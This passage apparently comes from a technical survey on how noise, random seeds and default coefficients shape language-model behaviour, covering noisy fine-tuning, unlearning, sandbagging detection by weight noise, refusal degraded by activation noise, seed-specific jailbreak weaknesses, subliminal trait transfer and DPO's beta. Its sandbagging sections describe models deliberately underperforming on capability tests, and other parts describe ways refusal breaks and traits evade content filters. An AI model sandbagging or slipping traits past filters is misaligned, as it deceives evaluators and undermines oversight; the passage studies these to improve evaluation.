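The noise still improves quality when its strength or distribution changes, and the win rates of noisy models trained on the same dataset differ by at most 2.6 points. Answer length varies much more, from 820 to 1,371 characters on Alpaca, so the settings are less interchangeable than their win rates suggest.

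The difference in results between uniform and Gaussian noise is hard to explain. The second-order penalty depends only on the noise's variance, not on the shape of its distribution. If the Gaussian entries had a standard deviation of 1 before scaling, that noise was about 1.7 times as strong as uniform noise at the same $\alpha$, equivalent to uniform noise with $\alpha$ near 9. Yet models trained with Gaussian noise gave longer answers than models trained at any uniform setting, on all three training sets. Either the approximation is incomplete or answer lengths vary a good deal between runs. Jain and colleagues used the same seed for every run, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

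Longer answers don't account for the whole gain from training with noise. When the researchers prevented an Alpaca model trained without noise from ending its answers before 250 tokens, its win rate with GPT-4 as judge rose only from 32.4% to 38.6%, compared with 62.0% for a model trained with noise. The researchers also judged 140 pairs of answers themselves, preferring the model trained with noise in 88 cases and the ordinary one in 30, with 22 draws. That is a 74.6% win rate without the draws, while GPT-4 gave the model trained with noise 92.8% on the same pairs, so GPT-4 probably exaggerates the benefit.

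The effect was smaller with QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less memory by training small added matrices on a compressed model. The 7B model's win rate on Alpaca rose from 26.7% to between 28.6% and 31.4%, depending on $\alpha$, and a 30B model gained between 0.1 and 2.1 points. Jain and colleagues usually reported the best of three values of $\alpha$, chosen on the same prompts they used for the final score, so the headline gains are somewhat inflated.

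*Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) later tried the method on medical language models and found that $\alpha=5$ worked best. This result may not confirm a default, because the paper prints the scale as $\sqrt{\alpha/(Ld)}$ instead of $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$. If the code matches this formula, the paper's $\alpha=5$ is equivalent to $\alpha=\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, in the original method, which is below all three values in the table.

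Multiple-choice scores, including TruthfulQA, stayed about the same in the 2023 experiments. Jain and colleagues did not rigorously test refusal or toxicity, and they warned that further training with noise might weaken a chat model's ability to avoid toxic answers.

### Noise in the retain target

Unlearning can make a model fail on harmless questions that happen to contain a word from the forgotten material. To measure this, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* replaces one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology papers used for unlearning. Zephyr-7B answered 59.8% of the altered questions correctly before unlearning with RMU and 47.3% after. The paper compares the forgotten words to a backdoor trigger, a hidden cue that makes a model misbehave, because unlearning trains the model to produce scrambled activations when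 those words appear.

Its remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), adds Gaussian noise $\delta$, with variance $\nu$ per entry, to the frozen model's activations on the text to retain during unlearning. The model being trained therefore has to match a slightly different target each time.

Noise in a target works differently from noise in an input. With RMU's squared distance, the expected retain loss is

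$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta - (h_0+\delta)\|^2 = \|h_\theta-h_0\|^2 + \nu d$$

As with redrawn targets, the extra term doesn't depend on the model in training. The average gradient is exactly what it was without noise, and there is no penalty on curvature. The paper's proof instead assumes that the trained model's own activations become noisy. From this it derives the probability that RNA cancels the effect of a trigger word:

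$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\|g_{\text{per}}\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance that the trigger causes, and $g_{\text{per}}$ and $g$ are the slopes of the loss with and without the trigger. The probability rises with $\nu$ but can't exceed one half. RMU's expected loss doesn't explain why its assumption would hold.

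RNA nevertheless helped in all nine unlearning methods tested on Zephyr. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 47.3% to 52.3% for RMU, from 43.3% to 56.6% for Adaptive RMU, and from 24.9% to 56.0% for one method based on direct preference optimization. In methods based on preference optimization, the noise passes through the frozen model's later layers before training compares outputs, so the curvature of those layers can shift the average target. For RMU, the benefit must come from the randomness of individual updates. The noise may weaken forgetting, because optimizers such as Adam divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so larger random gradients shrink the useful part of the update. Consistent with this, WMDP accuracy rose in all nine methods, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Repeating RMU without noise at a lower learning rate would test this explanation.

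Two common ways to limit overfitting were less reliable than RNA. Weight decay, which shrinks large parameters, beat RNA with one unlearning method. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero, beat RNA with another, but only because unlearning removed little knowledge and the model still scored 51.9% on WMDP.

The result holds under some changes to the noise level. As $\nu$ increased, accuracy on the altered questions first rose and then fell, and the methods based on preference training were more sensitive to $\nu$ than RMU and its variants. These comparisons used only Gaussian noise, so they don't show whether the noise's spread across directions matters.

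The paper also measured side behavior on eight benchmarks and describes most changes as below 1 point. TruthfulQA scores fell for seven of the nine methods, and scores on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements, fell for eight. Both fell by an average of 1.0 point. The nine models aren't independent, since they share the same starting point, but this looks more like a small average effect than random variation around zero. RNA models also relearned the forgotten material faster.

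### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Developers and regulators test models for dangerous abilities, but a model could hide them by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding noise to a model's parameters and checking whether its score goes up. Noise should lower the score of a model that is performing as well as it can, but in a sandbagging model it might disrupt the underperformance before it damages the hidden abilities, which would raise the score.

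Each noisy copy of the model keeps the same noise throughout a test, so it is a draw just as an RMU target is. Tice and colleagues used five draws at each standard deviation $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001, and divided the best score of any copy by the model's score without noise. They made models underperform by instructing them to answer wrongly, or by training them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password.

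The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every comparison. On grade-school math problems, for example, it was 1.80 for Llama-3-8B under instructions to fail and 1.14 under instructions to do well. In a third setting, Mistral Large received a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and two noisy copies solved all 30.

Ratios on multiple-choice tests need more careful interpretation. Phi-3-medium's best score on science questions was 10.3 times its original score. No score can exceed 100%, so the original was below 10%, far worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Noise that only made the model stop following its instructions and guess would multiply the score by at least 2.5. The math results are better evidence of hidden ability, since guessing rarely solves a math problem.

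The strength of the noise can't be a fixed default. For three combinations of model and test, the best $\sigma$ in an initial search was 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0052. The results also depend on the random draw of noise. In 61% of trials for one model and 100% for another, a single draw gave the sandbagging version a higher ratio than any seen for the normal version. Scores kept improving as Tice and colleagues increased the number of draws to 100.

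They also used two shapes of noise. In some experiments they disturbed every parameter independently, and in others they added a product of two thin random matrices to each linear layer, which runs faster. The methods match only in the variance of each entry, though they call them mathematically equivalent. The product has rank 8, so it can change a layer's output along only eight directions. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and the same variance per entry, the product's strongest effect in any direction is about 11 times that of independent noise. Both methods improved the performance of sandbagging models, but they were tested on different models and tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of shape.

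*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) changes several of these choices. It uses rank 32, draws one matrix from a uniform distribution and the other from a Gaussian, and scales their product to 1% of the size of the original weight matrix. A relative scale is easier to carry over between models, although 1% is still an arbitrary default.

A later test of the method was inconclusive. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build five models from Llama-3.3-70B, some of which sandbagged, while another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one model correctly at first, and two once it could train the models. The honest models had odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives, meant to cause false alarms. The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they already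 knew the answers. They considered it promising but found no strong evidence that it would have let the second team win.

Noise might also cause a false alarm by raising the score of an honest model if the test doesn't bring out its full ability. In the game, training on a single correct example recovered full performance from all the sandbagging models, but it also improved some honest ones. Tice and colleagues could easily have missed false alarms from noise, because the prompts for their normal models encouraged accurate answers.

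By late 2026, noise in all parameters had become a baseline for more selective methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that disturbing chosen attention heads, the separate units of a layer's attention mechanism, reveals hidden ability with little loss of accuracy in honest models. Models can detect noise in their activations, according to *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), and a model that notices a test might behave differently.

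### Why noise can reveal ability and remove refusal

Shahani and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that adding noise to a model's activations weakens refusal, probably through the same process by which noise exposes sandbagging. In both cases the model can produce an answer, but some further mechanism stops it. Noise that disables that mechanism raises a sandbagging model's score and makes a model that refuses harmful requests comply with more of them.

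A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose the gate works as long as its internal score stays above zero, and that score is normally $m_g$. The ability to write a correct answer likewise has a normal score of $m_c$. Noise adds an independent random amount with standard deviation $\tau$ to each. If $F$ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution, the chance that the model gives the answer is

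$$F\!\left(-\frac{m_g}{\tau}\right)F\!\left(\frac{m_c}{\tau}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that the gate fails, and the second is the chance that the ability survives. With $m_g=1$ and $m_c=3$, the model never answers without noise, but it answers 16% of the time at $\tau=1$ and 31% at $\tau=3$. The same noise lowers the score of a model with the same ability and no gate, from 100% without noise to 99.9% at $\tau=1$ and 84% at $\tau=3$.

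The calculation requires the gate to be more fragile than the ability behind it, and whether it is depends on the model and the task. Tice and colleagues point out that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may rely on more fragile abilities and show a weaker effect.

Several results suggest that refusal is often fragile. Gu, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, report that minor changes to activations can produce unsafe answers in models trained to refuse. Korznikov and colleagues got the same effect with fixed random vectors, so the noise doesn't have to keep changing to undermine refusal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *AsFT*, studied changes to parameters instead. They defined an alignment direction as the difference between a model's parameters before and after safety training, and found that changes perpendicular to it quickly damaged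 safety. A random change to billions of parameters is almost entirely perpendicular to any one direction, so most parameter noise may damage safety in the same way.

Where noise is added probably matters too. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) took parts from models that refuse malicious requests and transplanted them into versions without safety training. Transplanting the MLPs restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as transplanting the attention parts. Adding more MLP blocks from the safe model sometimes reduced refusal, so the effect of changing several layers isn't the sum of the effects of changing each one. If sandbagging depends on attention heads and refusal mostly on MLPs, adding noise only to attention might expose hidden ability with less damage to refusal. Measuring both behaviors under the same noise could test this.

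Noise can also protect refusal. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. The defense adds random noise to the embeddings and combines the results for each new token. Some jailbreaks rely on optimized strings of characters that can be even more fragile than refusal, so weak noise may disrupt the jailbreak before it disrupts refusal. Combining several noisy results also reduces the draw effect, which would remain in a single noisy copy of a model.

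## Random seeds and the particular model they produce

A seed starts the random number generator that supplies values such as a target vector or added noise. The model's computations use those values but not the seed itself. The generator follows a fixed formula, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. Different seeds give unrelated sequences, even if the seeds are consecutive, so a good result with seed 42 is no better evidence about seed 43 than about seed 9,000.

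Random choices made during training influence the finished model and can give it lasting habits. Before pretraining, a random number generator sets the model's weights to small values, which training then adjusts. The generator also determines the order of the training data by shuffling it. If training uses dropout, the generator picks which activations to set to zero at each step. When the finished model writes an answer, the generator also picks each token according to the model's probabilities, but this affects only that answer.

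### Twenty-five datasets with three seeds each

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether two pretraining runs on the same data, followed by the same safety training, produce models with the same weaknesses. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes that differ in sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, they took three models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds. The pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the data order, and training used no dropout.

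Chang and colleagues then gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times. Each prompt contained a harmful request surrounded by a jailbreak. Another model, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave every model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one for each prompt, and they correlated the profiles of every pair of models.

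Pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but with different post-training seeds, had an average correlation of 0.984. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, and also changing the data lowered it to 0.779. The first drop was 5.4 times as large as the second, and the order was the same for all 25 recipes.

Even a correlation of 0.811 overstates how much two runs share, because some prompts are easy or hard for every model. In one part of the test, 1,212 prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both from the rates. This increased the advantage of models from the same run over models that shared only their data from 0.210 to 0.525. The runs therefore differ a great deal in which combinations of template and request work.

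### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a non-refusal rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points. This noise lowers the measured correlation between any two models, and even two sets of answers from the same model would have a correlation below 1.

Chang and colleagues removed the noise with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Let $\rho$ be a model's reliability, the share of the variance in its measured rates that comes from real differences between prompts. Noise inflates the variance of the rates but, because it is independent in the two models, leaves their covariance alone. The correlation without noise is therefore

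$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

To estimate $\rho$, they split each model's answers into two halves of ten and correlated the rates from each. If that correlation is $r_h$, the reliability with all 20 answers is $2r_h/(1+r_h)$. For the recipe they studied most closely, the measured correlations were 0.930 within a run and 0.767 between runs, and the reliabilities were around 0.945. Dividing the measured correlations by the reliabilities gives about 0.98 within a run and 0.81 between runs. Without this correction, the post-training seed would seem to matter several times as much as it does.

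The correction can't remove mistakes that WildGuard makes consistently. WildGuard often mistook refusals for compliance, and it put average compliance at 52.8%, compared with an estimated 27.8% from an audit with human labels. Two models from one run tend to write similar answers, so WildGuard could make the same mistake on both and inflate their correlation. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote them. Models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's. WildGuard may exaggerate this gap, but it probably didn't create it, because the 95% interval for the human figure (0.036 to 0.294) excludes zero.

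### The same seed, run again

Chang and colleagues tested whether the pretraining seed determines a model's weaknesses by pretraining one of the models twice more with its original seed. Both reruns started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order. The researchers also trained two mixed versions, each with the initial weights of one DataDecide run and the data order of another.

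| What two pretraining runs share besides the data recipe | Correlation | Correlation when they share only the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.844 | 0.814 |
| Initial weights only | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| Data order only | 0.822 | 0.823 |

Reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between separate runs and a single shared run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. The pattern of weaknesses is therefore mostly specific to the run, and reusing the seed doesn't reproduce it.

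The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs and that the seed doesn't control.

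In a separate check, Chang and colleagues compared runs with the same seed step by step. After the first step, the weights differed by a few millionths of their overall length, and after 100 steps by about 2%. By the end of a full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed.

The small advantage of a repeated seed is uncertain because it comes from three runs. On harmless prompts, models with the same seed agreed slightly less (0.819) than models with different seeds (0.851). Differences of this size may be variation between runs.

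A seed does reproduce shorter training. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of 12 models with the same base model and post-training seed, changing only how the processors divided the work. The corrected correlation between the two versions of each model averaged 0.9999. Safety training moves the weights much less than pretraining does, so rounding errors probably grow less. The same may be true of RMU, which takes only a few hundred batches. But studying the same pretrained model as someone else requires its weights, because the seed and the data aren't enough to reproduce it.

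### Which prompts work and how often

The correlations measure whether the same prompts break both models, not how often each model breaks. If one model complied 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation would be 1. Average compliance depends much more on the data. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between the 150 models, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

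As with random steering vectors, averaging over thousands of prompts cancels out many differences between runs, but not all. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, the recipe that was safer on average produced the less safe model in 23.4% of cases.

Attacking a single model helps identify strong jailbreaks for models from other runs on the same data, but it is less reliable for ranking them. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke models from other runs only about 7% less often. The best of the 91 templates remained the best in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

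The profile is distinctive enough to identify which run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar profile among the models with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts.

### Seeds in fine-tuning

Most developers fine-tune an existing model rather than pretrain one, and the seed used in fine-tuning can noticeably affect how often the model complies with harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets with the safety questions removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and measured the share of 440 harmful requests that the models answered.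 After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model's share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Randomness in the answers explains part of this difference. With 440 requests, this randomness gives each score a standard error of at most 2 points, so the scores of five equally harmful models would typically span less than 5 points. The observed 9-point spread is also the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. But the scores still varied at temperature zero, where sampling can't affect the answers because a model always writes its most probable token.

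Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, so the mean effect is clear even though its size varies with the seed. Smaller effects are easier to get wrong. A higher temperature made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

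These results are compatible with the high correlations within a pretraining run, because models trained with different seeds can be most vulnerable to the same prompts even when their overall refusal rates differ. In a preliminary check on another 1-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues found that two post-training seeds gave refusal rates 5.6 points apart on one set of jailbreaks.

A fine-tuning seed may also have more influence when it sets new weights. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, some of which start from random values. Chang and colleagues added no new weights, so their post-training seed controlled only the order of examples. They cite earlier research on BERT, an older language model, in which fine-tuning seeds caused more disagreement on ordinary tasks than pretraining seeds did. That may be because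 fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds a new, randomly initialized output layer.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sharing a starting point matters much more in subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

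1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student model often outputs "cat", although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent initializations, and gave a mathematical explanation of the transfer that depends on both models starting from the same weights.

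For squared error, the argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that both models start from, and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ those of a teacher that has changed slightly. On any text, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the slope of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ toward the teacher's output, its parameters change by

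$$s = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta^{\top}s = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. A student with different parameters has a different slope, and its output differs from the teacher's for many reasons besides $\Delta$, so it isn't guaranteed to move in the teacher's direction. The argument applies to small changes and doesn't establish how much of a trait will pass to the student.

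"Starting point" here usually means the pretrained model that both teacher and student come from, not the random weights before pretraining. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and measured how much more likely the students became to name it. The table gives the share of students that scored above every control student, and the median increase among those students in percentage points:

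| Model | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| | Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| | Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B | Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| | Initial weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| | Data recipe only | 48% | 3.4 |
| | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

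Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared initialization, but it is much stronger when teacher and student come from the same pretrained model. This weakens the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that only networks that start out very similar develop the internal structure that transfer needs. Shared initial weights help in Pythia, even when the data order differs, but make no clear difference in OLMo. The OLMo models come from DataDecide, the collection that Chang and colleagues used, so the two studies agree that shared initial weights have little lasting effect on those models.

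Tang and colleagues also found that some public Pythia models, released as having different initialization seeds, had the same one, so they had to train new models for the comparison. Anyone who had used the released models to measure the effect of initial weights would have found none, because those models all started from the same weights.

The advantage of a shared model depends on how much of the teacher's output the student is trained on. When students were trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, including those for animal names, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, with animal names removed. Transfer fell sharply, but some remained within the same model, while almost none remained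 from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

The effect extends beyond small models and favorite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to count letters, then trained students on text the model wrote. Students from the same base model became 16.8 to 32.5 percentage points more accurate at counting, depending on the setup. A Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters scored 9.5% after the same treatment, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

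*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why the effect depends on a shared model. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a nearly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers teaches the student a similar shift. Other models represent the same concept in a different direction, so the numbers don't have the same effect on them. A student trained on text from a teacher steered with a random vector also learned that vector, although it acquired no recognizable trait.

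Side behavior could pass from one model to the next this way, because developers often train a model on text from an earlier version of it. If a random vector made the earlier version more willing to answer harmful requests, its successor might inherit the change from harmless text, and filters that look for harmful content would miss it. This is a hypothesis, since none of these researchers tested harmful compliance caused by a random default.

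Transfer also depends on settings that researchers rarely justify. LoRA's rank limits how many directions the added matrices can use. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for open models and saw clear transfer for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8 and strongly at rank 64. They also found that the seed for generating the numbers mattered much more than the seed for training the student. Two datasets from the same teacher can therefore differ in how strongly they pass on the trait.

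Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights and concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, but Tang and colleagues did see it in Pythia-160M. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer weakens as the LoRA rank rises, and that weak transfer also occurs between different base models.

### Interpretability tools have seeds too

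Researchers who look inside a model for the cause of a side behavior often use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of features, but the features learned depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found this dependence on the seed in three language models and several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, depended more on the seed than an older design that penalizes the total strength of the features.

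The features that aren't shared between seeds still have some structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording. Individual unstable features differ between seeds, but as a group they tend to occupy the same regions of activation space.

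The random seed can determine which dictionary of directions an autoencoder learns. For example, one dictionary might describe a plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other.

In the steering experiments, the features that made Llama answer harmful requests, such as "brand identity", came from a single autoencoder. Another seed might have produced a dictionary without a "brand identity" feature, even if steering in the same region would still cause harm. The finding that harmless-looking features can weaken refusal doesn't depend on any one feature, but a list of the most dangerous features might change with the seed.

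Refusal directions aren't comparable between pretraining runs either. Chang and colleagues computed them for 12 of their models. Directions from the same run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, but those from different runs on the same data averaged −0.021, about the same as unrelated vectors. The runs may still refuse in the same way, because rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting its weights to match would change its directions but not its answers. Each run can therefore end up with different coordinates.

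Chang and colleagues tested this by finding the rotation that best matched two models' activations on the same instructions. Removing another run's refusal direction from a model had almost no effect without the rotation. After rotation, removing it increased harmful compliance by 90% as much, on average, as removing the model's own direction. The evidence for a common mechanism is incomplete because some of the matches relied heavily on the fixed tokens that mark turns in a chat.

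The difference in coordinates also matters for random targets and steering vectors. A vector that happens to weaken refusal in one model has no particular relation to refusal in a separately pretrained one, even if the two have the same architecture and data. A researcher who tests a vector on the first model and reuses it on the second is in effect drawing a new random vector.

### How far this extends to larger models

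The evidence on jailbreaks stops at 1 billion parameters. On their main data recipe, Chang and colleagues found that the correlation between models from the same run exceeded the correlation between models from different runs by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The gap doesn't seem close to disappearing, but these models span less than a sevenfold range in size. Their training also left out reinforcement learning, which commercial developers use heavily. If larger models refused almost every jailbreak, their failure rates would have less room to differ between runs, though the few jailbreaks that still worked could vary.

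The best evidence from larger models concerns cognitive biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 biases, including being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds each. The models' patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data, and the fine-tuning seed added only modest variation. This agrees with the jailbreak results on the importance of pretraining. But OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the particular pretraining run.

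The main obstacle to a direct test is the computing time it requires. One pretraining rerun at 1 billion parameters took Chang and colleagues about 745 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips. They cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models differing only in their initial weights, which took about 15,000 hours of processor time per model on the older A100 chips. That project didn't train its models to refuse. Giving all ten the same safety training would extend the jailbreak comparison to models seven times larger without new pretraining.

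## Default coefficients, normalizations and random rewards

Nobody can predict from a random seed, such as 42, how it will affect a model. Coefficients are easier to interpret because the formula often shows which behavior a larger or smaller value favors. So are normalizations, which divide one quantity by another to keep numbers in a convenient range. Researchers often treat both as technical details and copy them from earlier work, as some do with steering strength and RMU's coefficient. In preference training and reinforcement learning, these choices affect how strongly a model follows human judgments, how long its answers are and which mistakes training corrects first.

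### What the penalty coefficient decides

If reinforcement learning from human feedback only maximized the reward model's scores, the trained model could drift toward text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. For a single prompt, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

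where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability in the reference model, and $r(y)$ its reward. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ is its coefficient.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, go through the solution. Let

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

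where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$ itself. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

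Suppose the reference model gives a rare answer 1% of the time and a common one 99% of the time, and the rare answer's reward is higher by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn rewards into preferences, this means people prefer the rare answer 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the rare answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 99.6%. With $\beta=0.5$, it multiplies them by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the probability rises to about 7%.

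| $\beta$ | Probability of the unusual answer after training | Majority needed to make both answers equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 91% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.2% | over 99.9% |

Choosing $\beta$ therefore means choosing how large a human majority should override the model's existing tendencies. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 can both be reasonable, but neither is neutral, because at 0.1 a 61% majority makes a one-in-a-hundred answer as common as its alternative, while at 0.5 this requires a 91% majority.

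The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$, so a value copied from one reward model to another has the same effect only if both score answers on the same scale.

### Where 0.1 came from

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same optimum without a reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and the term with $Z$ cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Training can then work directly on pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, by minimizing

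$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred answer.

An appendix to the 2023 paper sets $\beta=0.1$ as the default and $\beta=0.5$ for summarizing Reddit posts, with no reason given for either. In the example with the unusual answer, these values lead to 99.6% and 7% respectively. Rafailov and colleagues add that they "did not meaningfully tune" $\beta$ for summarization. They did try 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 on a task about writing positive film reviews, but they did so to plot the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

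Later researchers copied that value or someone else's. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses 0.1 for safety training. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) uses 0.01 because an existing model, zephyr-7b-dpo, was trained with it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the 5 from the recipe for OLMo 3, an open model, and uses 0.1 for two related methods. The 5 may constrain the model less than it appears to, because some versions of DPO divide each log probability by the number of tokens in the answer. If OLMo's recipe does this, a $\beta$ of 5 on 500-token answers corresponds to 0.01 in the original formula.

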